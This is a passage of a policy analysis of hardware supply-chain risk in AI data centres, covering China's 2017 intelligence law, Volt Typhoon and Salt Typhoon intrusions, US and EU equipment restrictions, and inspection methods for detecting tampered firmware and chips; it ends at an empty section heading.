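The first premise usually rests on the National Intelligence Law, which China adopted on 27 June 2017. Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, points out that the law does not define "intelligence work" and gives no explicit right to refuse. A company could complain about an improper demand, but perhaps only to the agency that made it. It would also have to keep the agency's secrets, so it could not warn its customers.

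American companies receive government demands too, but they can fight them in court. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in.

Nikakhtar (2024), a former US Commerce Department official, makes the strongest version of the claim that Chinese equipment is riskier because of where it was made. In *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, she testified that Chinese law obliges even private companies to serve the state, that the Communist Party routinely places officials inside them, and that Chinese hardware in American systems contains backdoors. The law does not show that these backdoors exist, because the state may not have used its power to order them.

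Some Chinese lawyers interpret the law more narrowly. Gu Bin, a law professor, argued that it allows only defensive intelligence work. The Diplomat (2019) replied that even on his reading, the law obliges citizens to spy on one another. A "defensive" limit would also give foreign customers little protection because, as Tanner notes, the law ties intelligence work to a definition of national security that includes economics and technology. In 2018, Huawei gave the FCC an opinion from two Chinese lawyers that no law lets the state order a manufacturer to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that the law's wording hardly matters when a company has no practical way to resist the Party.

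Clarke's point matters more to a buyer. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, the 2017 law partly put existing practice into writing, so the state's power over companies probably does not depend on how a court would interpret Article 7.

China's legal power also extends beyond Chinese brands. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US agency, warned that China's laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American companies in China to help its intelligence services. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American staff who often lacked the skill to check their work. Microsoft then stopped the practice. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025) explains that several of China's related security laws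 can apply outside its borders, so moving production abroad may not remove the problem.

Since September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. The Chinese government can therefore learn of a flaw before customers have a fix for it, and may not need to ask companies to tamper with their equipment.

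### Would it be worth the cost?

The strength of the second and fourth premises depends on the device or component. The second is stronger for inverters than for transceivers, because makers usually cannot update transceivers remotely. The fourth is stronger for chips than for firmware, because experts can examine firmware.

The third premise is the hardest to judge. Suspicion alone can hurt Chinese exporters. According to Quinn, Innolight's share price fell 10% in the week Reuters reported the draft ban on transceivers. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that the 2017 law hurt China by making other countries scrutinise its companies and citizens.

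The fear of losing customers should deter ordinary spying in peacetime more than sabotage in a war. If China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan, trade between them would probably have collapsed, and China would have few exports left to lose. But a hardware trojan has to go into the chip years earlier, while there is still plenty of trade to protect, whereas a malicious update can be sent after the war starts. The compulsion argument is therefore most convincing for equipment that its maker can update or control remotely.

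### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Two Chinese hacking campaigns are the best test so far of whether avoiding Chinese brands keeps Chinese hackers out. US agencies say the group Volt Typhoon has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations to prepare to disrupt them in a crisis. Several overlapping groups, together labelled Salt Typhoon, spy mainly through telephone and internet companies. The FBI counts victims in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations*.

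The table lists flaws that official advisories connect with each campaign. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

| Campaign | Product | Maker | Flaw | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | FortiGate firewall | Fortinet, US | CVE-2022-42475 | Running code through the remote-login service |
| Volt Typhoon | ADSelfService Plus password software | ManageEngine, India | CVE-2021-40539 | Skipping the login |
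| Volt Typhoon | WARP, IPVPN and MPVPN network devices | FatPipe, US | CVE-2021-27860 | Uploading files |
| Salt Typhoon | Connect Secure and Policy Secure remote access | Ivanti, US | CVE-2024-21887, often after CVE-2023-46805 | Skipping the login and running commands |
| Salt Typhoon | PAN-OS firewall software | Palo Alto Networks, US | CVE-2024-3400 | Running commands without logging in |
| Salt Typhoon | IOS XE router software | Cisco, US | CVE-2023-20198 and CVE-2023-20273 | Creating an administrator account and taking full control |
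| Salt Typhoon | IOS and IOS XE "Smart Install" feature | Cisco, US | CVE-2018-0171 | Running code remotely |

CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024, describes the FortiGate case. The attackers probably got in through an unpatched FortiGate, where they also found the login details of an administrator for the whole network. The advisory lists Citrix and NETGEAR, both American, among the other brands whose flaws the group commonly exploits. Tenable's *Volt Typhoon* summarises an earlier advisory that covers the ManageEngine and FatPipe flaws.

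The list of flaws that Salt Typhoon used comes from NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 13 countries issued together. The agencies had not seen the attackers use any zero-days (flaws the maker does not yet know about), and one of the Cisco flaws was seven years old. Once inside a router, the attackers sometimes turned on its own traffic-copying feature and sent the copies out through a tunnel. The agencies say they still know too little about how the attackers first got in, so the list is probably incomplete.

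A ban on Chinese equipment would not have removed any of these vulnerabilities. But the record does not show that American equipment is worse, because attackers have to exploit whatever their targets use, and American networks contain much more Cisco equipment than Huawei equipment. A fair comparison would divide the share of break-ins involving each country's equipment by that equipment's share of installed devices. If American brands accounted for 95% of the devices and 95% of the break-ins, they would be no riskier than average. The advisories do not give the figures needed for this comparison.

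Supporters of restrictions can also reply that access through a supplier, held in reserve for a crisis, would leave no break-in to record. Volt Typhoon makes it more plausible that an attacker would hold access in reserve. It stayed in some networks for at least five years, stealing little except passwords and information about the network. CISA and its partners concluded that it was waiting for a conflict. At some sites it could have interfered with the heating and cooling of server rooms, which is a direct threat to a data centre.

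Volt Typhoon had to maintain its access, which left traces for investigators to find. In one network, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years to keep its passwords current. A dormant backdoor would need no such upkeep and could stay hidden longer. But the campaign also shows that China can gain access for use in a crisis without a supplier's help, which makes a risky backdoor less necessary.

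### China's complaint about American chips

American equipment could also contain a backdoor that leaves no trace until someone uses it, and China has made this complaint. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that US experts had said the technology for tracking and remotely disabling Nvidia's chips was mature, but it published no technical evidence.

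Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Days later, its chief security officer argued that a built-in kill switch would be a vulnerability because hackers could exploit it.

China later restricted foreign products more broadly. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had required new data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. Chinese hackers had already exploited flaws in some of those two companies' products.

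The public evidence against the H20 is no stronger than the evidence against Chinese transceivers. But China's general fear of American equipment has better support, since leaked documents confirm that the NSA tampered with network equipment on its way to customers. Both governments also want to build up their own manufacturers, and security accusations help them do it.

Origin therefore matters when a government hostile to the buyer has power over the maker. An American AI company faces more risk from a Chinese maker than from an American one, and the opposite is true for a Chinese company.

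### Other ways to predict the risk

A buyer can ask how good the firmware is, whether outsiders can reach the device, who controls its updates, and what an attacker could reach from the device. The answers predict break-ins by any attacker, including a Chinese one.

An easy first check on firmware is whether the manufacturer still supports it. Volt Typhoon hid its activity behind the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers. According to the US Justice Department, the vast majority were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security fixes. Raptor Train, a similar network run by the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group, infected more than 200,000 devices, including web cameras, video recorders and firewalls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says these networks take in any vulnerable device that attackers can exploit at scale. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security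 Centre and its partners warned that China-linked groups now use such networks strategically.

Firmware quality also varies between companies from the same country. Huawei's British evaluation centre found serious defects in the company's software, but those defects are not evidence about the quality of Innolight's.

The table compares some typical devices.

| Device | Can outsiders reach it? | Who can change its firmware? | What could an attacker reach? |
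|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese transceiver | Only through the switch | The operator, with a file from the maker | One link, or more if the switch has a bug |
| American edge router, no longer supported | Yes | The operator, but no more fixes are coming | All traffic that leaves the site |
| American BMC on a poorly separated management network | Possibly | The operator, or an intruder | The whole server, including any weights on it |
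| Chinese inverter with remote service | Yes | The maker, at any time | The power it supplies, and any network it shares |

The router is much easier to attack than the transceiver and exposes far more, but someone who judged only by origin would replace the transceiver first. Origin matters most for the inverter, because its maker can change the device without the operator's help. Its origin would matter less if the operator cut off its remote connection and tested every update.

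### Cheaper flaws

Artificial intelligence is making vulnerabilities cheaper to find. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, plus 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

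This affects a government's choice between using a flaw and planting a backdoor. Planting one is cheaper only if

*B* + *d* × *L* < *F*

where *B* is the cost of planting the backdoor, *d* is the chance that someone finds it and traces it to the maker, *L* is the resulting loss to the country's exporters, and *F* is the cost of getting the same access through a flaw. Suppose *B* is $1 million, *d* is 1% and *L* is $10 billion. The left side is then $101 million, nearly all of it from the risk of discovery. The figures are invented, but a government could buy a lot of hacking for that much. Hackers may get caught too, but that does not usually cost their country an export industry.

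AI lowers *F*, and it may raise *d*, because a tool that finds accidental flaws in firmware can also find deliberate ones. Both changes make a firmware backdoor less attractive. AI does much less to expose a trojan in a chip, because the buyer has no code to examine.

Defenders can use the same tools, however. If makers find and fix most of the flaws in their products, *F* could rise again, and a government that wants access for many years may prefer a backdoor that the maker will never fix. *F* is also very high for a transceiver, which an outsider cannot reach directly, so there is still a reason to tamper with one even if flaws become easier to find. Power equipment is likely to benefit least from the fixes, because operators are reluctant to interrupt a working UPS or relay to update it. A flaw that AI finds today may therefore remain usable for years.

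## What have governments restricted, and what do the rules leave out?

If origin matters mainly for equipment that its maker can control remotely, restrictions on that equipment would do the most good. The US rules only partly target it. For example, they block new foreign-made home routers but so far do not cover the typical UPS in an AI data centre.

### How the Covered List works

Almost every electronic product emits some radio energy, so its maker needs authorisation from the FCC before selling it in the United States. The FCC refuses to authorise anything on its Covered List. According to a July fact sheet (FCC, 2026), the agency can add equipment to the list only when national security authorities tell it to, and must then do so.

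An entry on the FCC's Covered List normally affects only new models. Companies can go on importing and selling models that the FCC has already authorised, owners can keep what they have, and the restriction does not apply to purchases by federal agencies. Companies can therefore still import a foreign inverter that the FCC authorised in June 2026, although officials decided in July that such inverters pose an "unacceptable risk". Exempting existing models avoids a sudden shortage, but dependence on foreign equipment falls only as those models go out of production.

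The FCC also limits changes to models that it authorised before their category went on the list. For inverters, it has waived this limit for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. The waiver is sensible because an inverter without security fixes is easier to hack. But it also leaves makers with a way to send malicious updates.

For its first few years, the FCC's list named companies, starting in March 2021 with Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added a whole product category, drones made in any foreign country, regardless of the manufacturer. It added routers on 23 March 2026, then inverters and mobile robots on 28 July. A category is harder to evade than a company name because a firm cannot get around it by setting up a new subsidiary, but it treats German and Chinese manufacturers alike.

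A maker can ask the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) for an exemption, called a Conditional Approval. For routers and inverters, the Department of Homeland Security can grant one too. The Legal 500 reports that applicants must commit to a plan to move production to the United States.

The router entry covers only consumer-grade models, so it excludes the large routers and switches in a data centre. It also does little about old home routers, because it bans new foreign models, while the unsupported American ones that Volt Typhoon hijacked can stay in use.

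### Inverters and "local impacts"

The July entry covered foreign-made inverters with parts that allow remote communication or control. On 20 August the FCC (2026) published a narrower definition from the Department of War. An inverter now has to meet two conditions:

- It works in parallel with the utility's supply and sometimes delivers power to the grid.
- It contains a part for remote communication, control or monitoring, or can accept one.

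The department clarified that wired connections such as Ethernet count under the rule, as well as radios. A maker cannot avoid the rule by selling an inverter with an empty slot for a modem.

All other inverters came off the list. The department reasoned that inverters that cannot connect to the grid carry risks "limited to local impacts which can generally be managed on a local system level". Most UPS units in data centres appear to fall into this group, because they draw power from the grid but do not send any back. Some newer models can send power back, and those would probably still be on the list.

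A "local" impact could be severe at a large AI data centre. If a manufacturer disabled the UPS units at a one-gigawatt site, every chip in the building might stop while the grid coped well. The August definition also excludes the inverters that keep an off-grid solar site running.

The department also considered only inverters that supply power to the grid. But UPS units can disturb the grid too if they switch many data centres to backup power at once, as happened by accident in Virginia.

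The gap may matter little now, since no Chinese company is among the five leading UPS suppliers in North America. Operators can also manage much of the risk themselves, as the department suggested, for instance by keeping UPS units off outside networks, though the new definition does not require them to.

### What counts as "foreign-produced"

In July the FCC accepted a definition of a foreign-produced inverter as one made in a foreign country, "regardless of the nationality of the producer". Since August, an inverter has counted as foreign unless it meets one of two tests. The first is that it qualifies for a US manufacturing tax credit, which rules out material assistance from certain foreign entities. The second is that it is built in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. That threshold rises to 75% for deliveries from 2029.

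President Trump's August 2026 order on the bulk-power system (roughly, power stations and high-voltage transmission) instead defines equipment as foreign-produced if it is "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". On a plain reading, final assembly in Texas would make a device domestic. The table applies both definitions to hypothetical grid-connected inverters with remote monitoring.

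| Inverter | FCC's inverter entry | Bulk-power order |
|---|---|---|
| Made in Germany by a German company | Foreign; new models need an exemption | Foreign, but legal unless officials find a link to a hostile state and an undue risk |
| Assembled in Texas, 60% American components by cost, no tax credit | Foreign; new models need an exemption | Apparently domestic |
| Assembled in Texas, 70% American components by cost, Chinese controller and firmware | Domestic | Apparently domestic |

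The last row is the most worrying for security. If the components cost $10,000, the controller and modem might account for $500 of that. A maker could buy both from China and still pass the 65% test, while a German inverter with German firmware would fail, because the test measures only cost, regardless of who wrote the firmware.

The Department of Energy, which must carry out the order, has asked the public how to define "foreign-produced", according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026). What counts as foreign-produced could therefore change.

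### Chips from listed companies

Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has also refused to authorise a product that contains a "logic-bearing" component from a company named on the Covered List, if it would have refused the same product from that company. For example, Huawei cannot get a new network switch authorised, so neither can an American company if the switch contains a Huawei chip.

The Vanguard USA's *FCC blocks two devices over Huawei unit HiSilicon's chip* (2026) describes the first use of this rule. On 22 October the FCC announced that it had stopped a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter from going on sale because both contained a chip from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. HiSilicon advertises the chip for surveillance cameras. FCC chairman Brendan Carr called the equipment "potential spyware", but the FCC did not report finding anything malicious in the chip and did not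 name the two products.

This rule addresses the risk better than a test based on final assembly, because a malicious chip is just as dangerous in equipment assembled in America. But it applies only to companies that the list names. The FCC (2026) noted in July that the inverter entry identifies equipment "by place of production, not by entity", so it does not trigger the rules for named companies. An American manufacturer can therefore still buy a controller from a Chinese inverter company that the list does not name.

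The rule probably affects few transceivers either. The list does not name Innolight or Eoptolink, and both buy their signal processors from American firms. Complying may be hardest for companies with long supply chains because, according to The Legal 500, there is no central list of all the entities whose components trigger a ban. A manufacturer has to work out for itself whether each chip supplier belongs to a listed company.

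### The draft restriction on transceivers

The US government has considered further restrictions on data-centre equipment at least twice in 2026. In February, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved a Commerce Department measure before a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The measure would have restricted sales of Chinese equipment for US data centres. The delay suggests that officials were willing to trade the measure off against other goals, though it does not prove that they thought the risk was small.

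The idea returned in August, when Reuters reported the draft ban on new Chinese transceivers. Hendel and Desrochers (2026), in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, cite three industry officials who confirmed that the administration was considering it. These officials' companies were worried about how much the ban would cover. The government officials behind the draft want to prevent data theft, malware and disruption, but it is unclear whether they would define a Chinese transceiver by its maker, its factory or its components. A ban on all foreign-made transceivers, like the inverter entry, would also affect American companies that assemble theirs in Asia.

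Microsoft took its objections to the National Security Council and the White House science office, according to Tom's Hardware. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, also lobbied. Its general counsel, John Miller, said the ban could nearly halt data centre construction, because AI chips would sit unused until operators could connect them.

Miller's warning fits an immediate ban on all Chinese modules better than an ordinary Covered List entry, which would let companies keep importing models that were already authorised. Such an entry would affect data centres mainly when they moved to a faster generation of modules. But The Vanguard USA notes that the FCC has given itself the power to ban models it authorised earlier, so companies cannot be sure they could keep importing them.

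Officials have also discussed a compromise that would cover only 3.2-terabit-per-second modules. Makers do not expect to expand production of these until 2028, and data centres would not start installing them until 2029. The delay would give American manufacturers time to build more capacity, and buyers would not have to find alternatives to the modules they buy today.

For the same reason, the compromise would do almost nothing for security before 2029. A slower module can switch off its laser just as easily, and Chinese makers could keep selling millions of slower modules each year. An operator could also use two 1.6-terabit modules instead of one faster module, although that would use more space and power. The compromise makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers than as protection against a backdoor.

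The administration does not appear to have made a decision on transceivers. They were not among the restricted categories that The Legal 500 listed on 10 November 2026.

### The order on power equipment

Trump signed the bulk-power order on 26 August 2026. An article in a trade magazine, T&D World's *Trump Blocks Some Foreign-Made Grid Equipment in U.S. Citing ‘National Emergency’*, describes it as prohibiting any foreign-produced equipment for the system. The text, which the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) reproduces, is much narrower. It prohibits a purchase, import, transfer or installation only if a foreign party has an interest in the property and the Secretary of Energy makes two findings:

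- The equipment, or a critical component, its software or its remote service, comes from a "Covered Foreign Entity".
- The transaction poses an undue risk, for example of sabotage or a disruption to supply.

Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* explains that the term "Covered Foreign Entity" covers countries under a US arms embargo or sanctions, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also includes companies that these governments own, control or have jurisdiction over, so a European company's factory in Shanghai might count.

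The order's list of equipment includes substation transformers, protective relays, battery storage, grid-connected inverters and backup generators. It also includes "uninterruptible power supply systems supporting critical infrastructure", which seems to fill the gap the FCC left in August. But the list applies to items used in the bulk-power system's substations, control rooms and power stations, and an uninterruptible power supply beside a row of AI servers is in none of these places. The Department of Energy could settle in its rules whether the order covers such a unit.

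The Chinese transformers at Colossus arrived before the order. The order would cover a similar purchase today only if the units were for a substation that counts as part of the bulk-power system, which excludes local distribution. If it did apply, the department could block even a transformer with no electronics, because a possible disruption to supply is reason enough, even without evidence that the unit could contain a backdoor.

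The order can also apply to equipment that utilities have already installed. After making the required findings, the department can tell owners to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment, but it must first consider safety and whether replacements are available. The National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) questions how far this power goes. The emergency law behind the order lets the president regulate property in which a foreigner has an interest, so he may not be able to order a utility to remove a transformer that it owns outright.

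Trump issued a similar order in May 2020. Its main result was a December 2020 ban on certain Chinese equipment serving critical defence sites. The Biden administration revoked the ban four months later. This time, the order gave the department until about 9 October to collect comments and until about 24 December 2026 to publish its rules, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). No rule had appeared by early November.

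### Europe's approach

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new version of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Under it, the Commission could designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, then restrict suppliers from those countries in 18 critical sectors, including energy and digital infrastructure. The proposal does not name China. It needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

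The proposed restrictions would apply to the most important parts of a network, which officials would identify through risk assessments. Mobile phone companies would have 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' components from these parts. That would go further than the Covered List, which normally doesn't affect equipment already installed. The restrictions could later extend to data centres, but the Commission would first have to assess which of their equipment is important.

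Since May 2025, Lithuanian law has barred Chinese manufacturers from remote access to the control systems of larger solar, wind and battery sites. Owners can still use a Chinese inverter if its maker cannot log in to it. This addresses the kind of control that Deye's disabled inverters revealed, and costs much less than replacing the hardware. It would not stop a malicious function already in the firmware that needed no outside command.

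### Which rule reaches which equipment

In the table, "battery store" means the container-sized kind outside a data centre. The table leaves out the router entry because that entry covers none of these devices.

| Rule | New or installed | Transceiver | UPS | Transformer | Battery store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered List, named companies | New models | If a listed company makes it | Unclear | No, unless electronics come with it | Unclear |
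| Component rule | New models | If it has a listed company's logic chip | Unclear | No, unless electronics come with it | Unclear |
| Inverter entry | New models | No | Only if it can feed the grid | No | The inverter, not the cells |
| Draft transceiver ban | Probably new models | Yes, perhaps only the fastest | No | No | No |
| Bulk-power order | Both, after official findings | No | Named, but perhaps not inside a data centre | In bulk-power substations | Named, but perhaps not at every site |
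| EU proposal | Both | Possible | Possible | Electronics only | Electronics, not the cells |

No US rule yet covers the power units in server racks, unless they fall under FCC restrictions because they contain a listed company's components. The rules also do little about Western-made BMCs or edge routers with poor security.

### Security aims and industrial aims

Officials have justified the inverter entry and the bulk-power order by saying that a hostile state might attack through the equipment or cut off supplies. More American factories would help with the supply risk, which is a legitimate security concern, but would help much less against attacks if the firmware still came from abroad.

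The exemptions show how closely security and domestic manufacturing have become linked as aims. A promise to move production to the United States does not make the inverters on sale today any safer, although officials also consider each product's risk before granting a Conditional Approval. The Department of War said it exempted inverters that qualify for the manufacturing tax credit because Congress and the president had already decided to treat them as domestic, and it did not cite any technical examination.

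Trade policy has also influenced the FCC's rules on testing. On 29 October 2026 it voted to stop accepting tests from laboratories in China and other countries that do not treat American laboratories equally, according to The Korea Times' *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). The change takes effect in December 2028. Many manufacturers will have to find new laboratories, because those in China tested 82% of devices in 2025 and American ones about 4%. Carr warned that Chinese laboratories see confidential product details months before a launch and could let insecure equipment through. But the tests mainly measure radio emissions, so moving them elsewhere would not reveal a backdoor.

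Mint's *Trump Signs Order to Ban Some Foreign Energy Equipment From Grid* reports that SolarEdge, Enphase and Tesla could benefit from the bulk-power order. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association welcomed the order. Others in the industry supported its purpose but wanted restrictions based on what equipment can do, as Trabish (2026) reports in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*. Their criticism is fair if the concern is remote shutdown, because rules based on function would cover a connected UPS but not a plain transformer. It is weaker if the concern is supply, since a plain transformer can take years to replace.

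### Delay, price and retaliation

For AI companies, delay could easily cost more than higher prices. Suppose a cluster needs 100,000 transceivers at $1,000 each to connect chips worth $1 billion. If a ban raised the price of transceivers by 20%, the operator would pay an extra $20 million. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, the cost of leaving them idle is

*D* = *V* × *m* / 60

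where *V* is the value of the chips and *m* is the delay in months. A three-month wait would cost $50 million, and even five weeks would cost about as much as the price rise. These figures are invented, but they help explain why Microsoft lobbied against the ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, expects Amazon and Microsoft to bear the cost first.

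Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* say that complying with the bulk-power order could also make power projects slower and more expensive. This may happen even before any rule exists, because a company that orders a transformer now does not know whether it will be allowed to install it.

RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* estimates that serious disruptions to the supply of key parts for grid-connected power could reduce the capacity available in 2030 by roughly 7% to 31%, depending on the scenario. Building off-grid would not avoid the problem, because those sites need many of the same parts. RAND modelled disruptions in general, not the effect of the new rules. Its results support finding other suppliers, but also keeping existing ones until replacements are ready.

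China could respond to a transceiver ban by withholding indium phosphide, a crystal used in the lasers of many fast transceivers. China has required a licence to export it since February 2025. China also refines about 70% of the world's indium, and AXT, an American company and one of the main suppliers of indium phosphide wafers, makes them there. If China refused licences, Coherent and Lumentum could run short of indium phosphide just as American buyers turned to them to replace Chinese modules.

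Japanese companies also make the wafers, so supply would not stop completely. China would be taking a risk too, because the United States could withhold the signal processors that Innolight and Eoptolink need.

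## What can an operator check before installing equipment?

Most Chinese-made equipment is still legal to buy for an AI data centre, so operators have to decide for themselves what to trust. The table lists the checks they can make, in order from choosing the supplier to switching the device on.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and sub-supplier review | Unknown resellers, owners under hostile control | One dishonest employee, or secret government orders |
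| Component lists | Known vulnerabilities, parts from banned companies | Anything the maker leaves off the list |
| Contract terms | Remote access and updates the operator did not expect | A maker that breaks the contract |
| Tamper-evident shipping | Clumsy interception | Skilled resealing, and all tampering at the factory |
| Sample teardown | Parts added to a whole batch | A few altered units, changes inside chips |
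| X-ray and radio scans | Extra parts, active transmitters | Altered firmware or chips, silent radios |
| Firmware comparison | Firmware that someone changed after the maker released it | A backdoor in the official release |
| Attestation at first start | The same, plus counterfeit devices | A backdoor in the official release, most added parts |

### Before the order

A supplier review should establish who owns the company, who writes the firmware and who controls the keys that sign updates. It also has to cover more than the direct supplier, because the chips and software usually come from other firms. Thiergart and colleagues want suppliers to pass their security obligations on to subcontractors, and operators to check suppliers up to three tiers down the supply chain. Such a review was probably Hezbollah's best chance of avoiding the booby-trapped pagers, although the fake online shops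 might have reassured it.

The operator can then ask for a hardware list, which names every part on the circuit boards, and a software list, which names every program and code library in the firmware. These lists are most useful when a new flaw becomes public. With software lists, an operator could have found within minutes every server that ran AMI's MegaRAC, whatever the server's brand.

The hardware list should include parts that the maker has switched off, such as the unused radios that inverter documents often omit. An operator can verify this list by taking a unit apart. The software list is harder to check, and it will not include any backdoor the maker has written.

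The contract can require the maker to log in only when the operator's staff open a connection, and to supply updates as files that staff can test before installing. It can also require the maker to disclose any function like Deye's authorisation check and to announce any change of factory or component. These terms work well with careless or pushy makers, but a maker that ignores them still has the same technical access unless the operator blocks it.

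### When the crate arrives

Numbered seals, photographs of the packed crate and a record of its exact weight make a shipment riskier to intercept, but they are unlikely to stop an intelligence agency, which can practise on identical packaging. Hiding the destination, as Cisco tried to do with false addresses, may work better. An operator could also pick units at random from a distributor's stock, so that nobody knows in advance which ones it will get.

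Changes in packaging, specifications, factory or seller are reasons to inspect a delivery more closely, according to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce.

X-rays show chips, solder joints and wires without destroying the device, so an operator could scan every unit and compare it with a reference image. An extra chip would probably stand out, but an altered transistor is far too small to see. The reference image must also come from a unit known to be clean, which Hezbollah could not have had for its pagers because Israel had created the model itself.

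Staff can scan for radios by running the device in a shielded room and recording what it transmits. This would reveal a modem that regularly contacts a mobile network. A receiver waiting for a signal emits very little, and a radio that is switched off emits nothing, so staff also need to open some units and look for antennas.

To compare firmware, staff copy it from the device and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. They compare the hash with the maker's published value and with the hashes of other units. Reading the memory chip directly is safer than relying on the device's own output, which malware can falsify. The iLOBleed malware, for example, blocked firmware updates but reported them as installed. Even a direct reading would miss an implant like the one in *Modchips of the State*, which altered the firmware as it left the memory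 chip.

When an operator compares firmware across units, it helps to include a few that someone else bought. If the maker has put special firmware in one customer's order, that customer's units will match each other but not the ones sold elsewhere.

### How many units to open

Suppose a company buys a million transceivers, opens 1,000 chosen at random and finds that none has been altered. By the same reasoning as for the Department of Energy's 30 inverters, the 95% upper bound *f* on the share of altered modules is

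*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

where *n* is the number opened. For *n* = 1,000, *f* is about 0.3%, so up to 3,000 of the million could still be altered. The next table shows how likely the same sample is to include at least one altered module.

| Altered modules in a million | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Practically certain |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
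| 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

Sampling therefore works well when a factory adds a part to every board, but poorly when someone alters a few units for one target. If ten modules had been altered, the company would have to open about 259,000 modules to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The risk from missing a few altered devices in a sample depends on the type of device. Ten sabotaged transceivers could break ten links, a minor disruption. An attacker who wanted to stop a whole site would need thousands, and sampling would probably expose them. But someone trying to steal data might need only one altered baseboard management controller (BMC), which a sample would almost certainly miss.

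The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise an altered module when they open it. If they recognise only half of the altered modules, the upper bound doubles to 0.6%. If the change is inside a chip and they look only at the circuit board, they will miss it even after opening 1,000 modules. A trojan in the chip's design is in every unit, so inspectors could find it by checking one module, but they would have to examine the chip's transistors.

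### Looking for changes inside a chip

The best public test of this kind of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues looked for changes in four chips. Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the team had both the finished chips and their layout files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so the "red team" altered the files instead. For each chip, it made ten changes at random positions, either adding a logic cell or replacing one with another. The "blue team" then searched for differences between the chips and the files without knowing where the changes were.

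The cells are in the lowest layer of a chip, underneath the wiring, so the blue team worked from the back. It milled away most of the silicon, etched off more with a chemical and photographed what was left with an electron microscope. Software joined the images and lined them up with the layout. It searched for added cells by checking for electrical contacts where the layout showed only filler, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with others that had the same label.

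| Chip generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three it missed were replaced cells in the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. Better microscopes and a clean room would probably help. The false alarms are manageable, because an expert can recheck the few hundred flagged cells out of more than a million.

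This is encouraging for a chip designer that wants to check its foundry, but much less so for data centre operators, who rarely have the layout files for the chips they buy. They could compare chips from different batches, which might expose a change to one batch but not a trojan present in all of them. Even the layout files would not reveal a trojan that the designer had inserted. Some trojans, such as ones built from the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found, would also be harder to see than the red team's changes.

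Imaging is also slow. The 28-nanometre images covered slightly less than one square millimetre. At the same speed, a chip of 100 square millimetres would take more than five months. Even at 36 hours per chip, one microscope would need four years to image 1,000 chips. The signal processors in the fastest transceivers also have much smaller features, often from the 5-nanometre generation or newer, and the study did not test any chips with features that small.

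### Attestation, step by step

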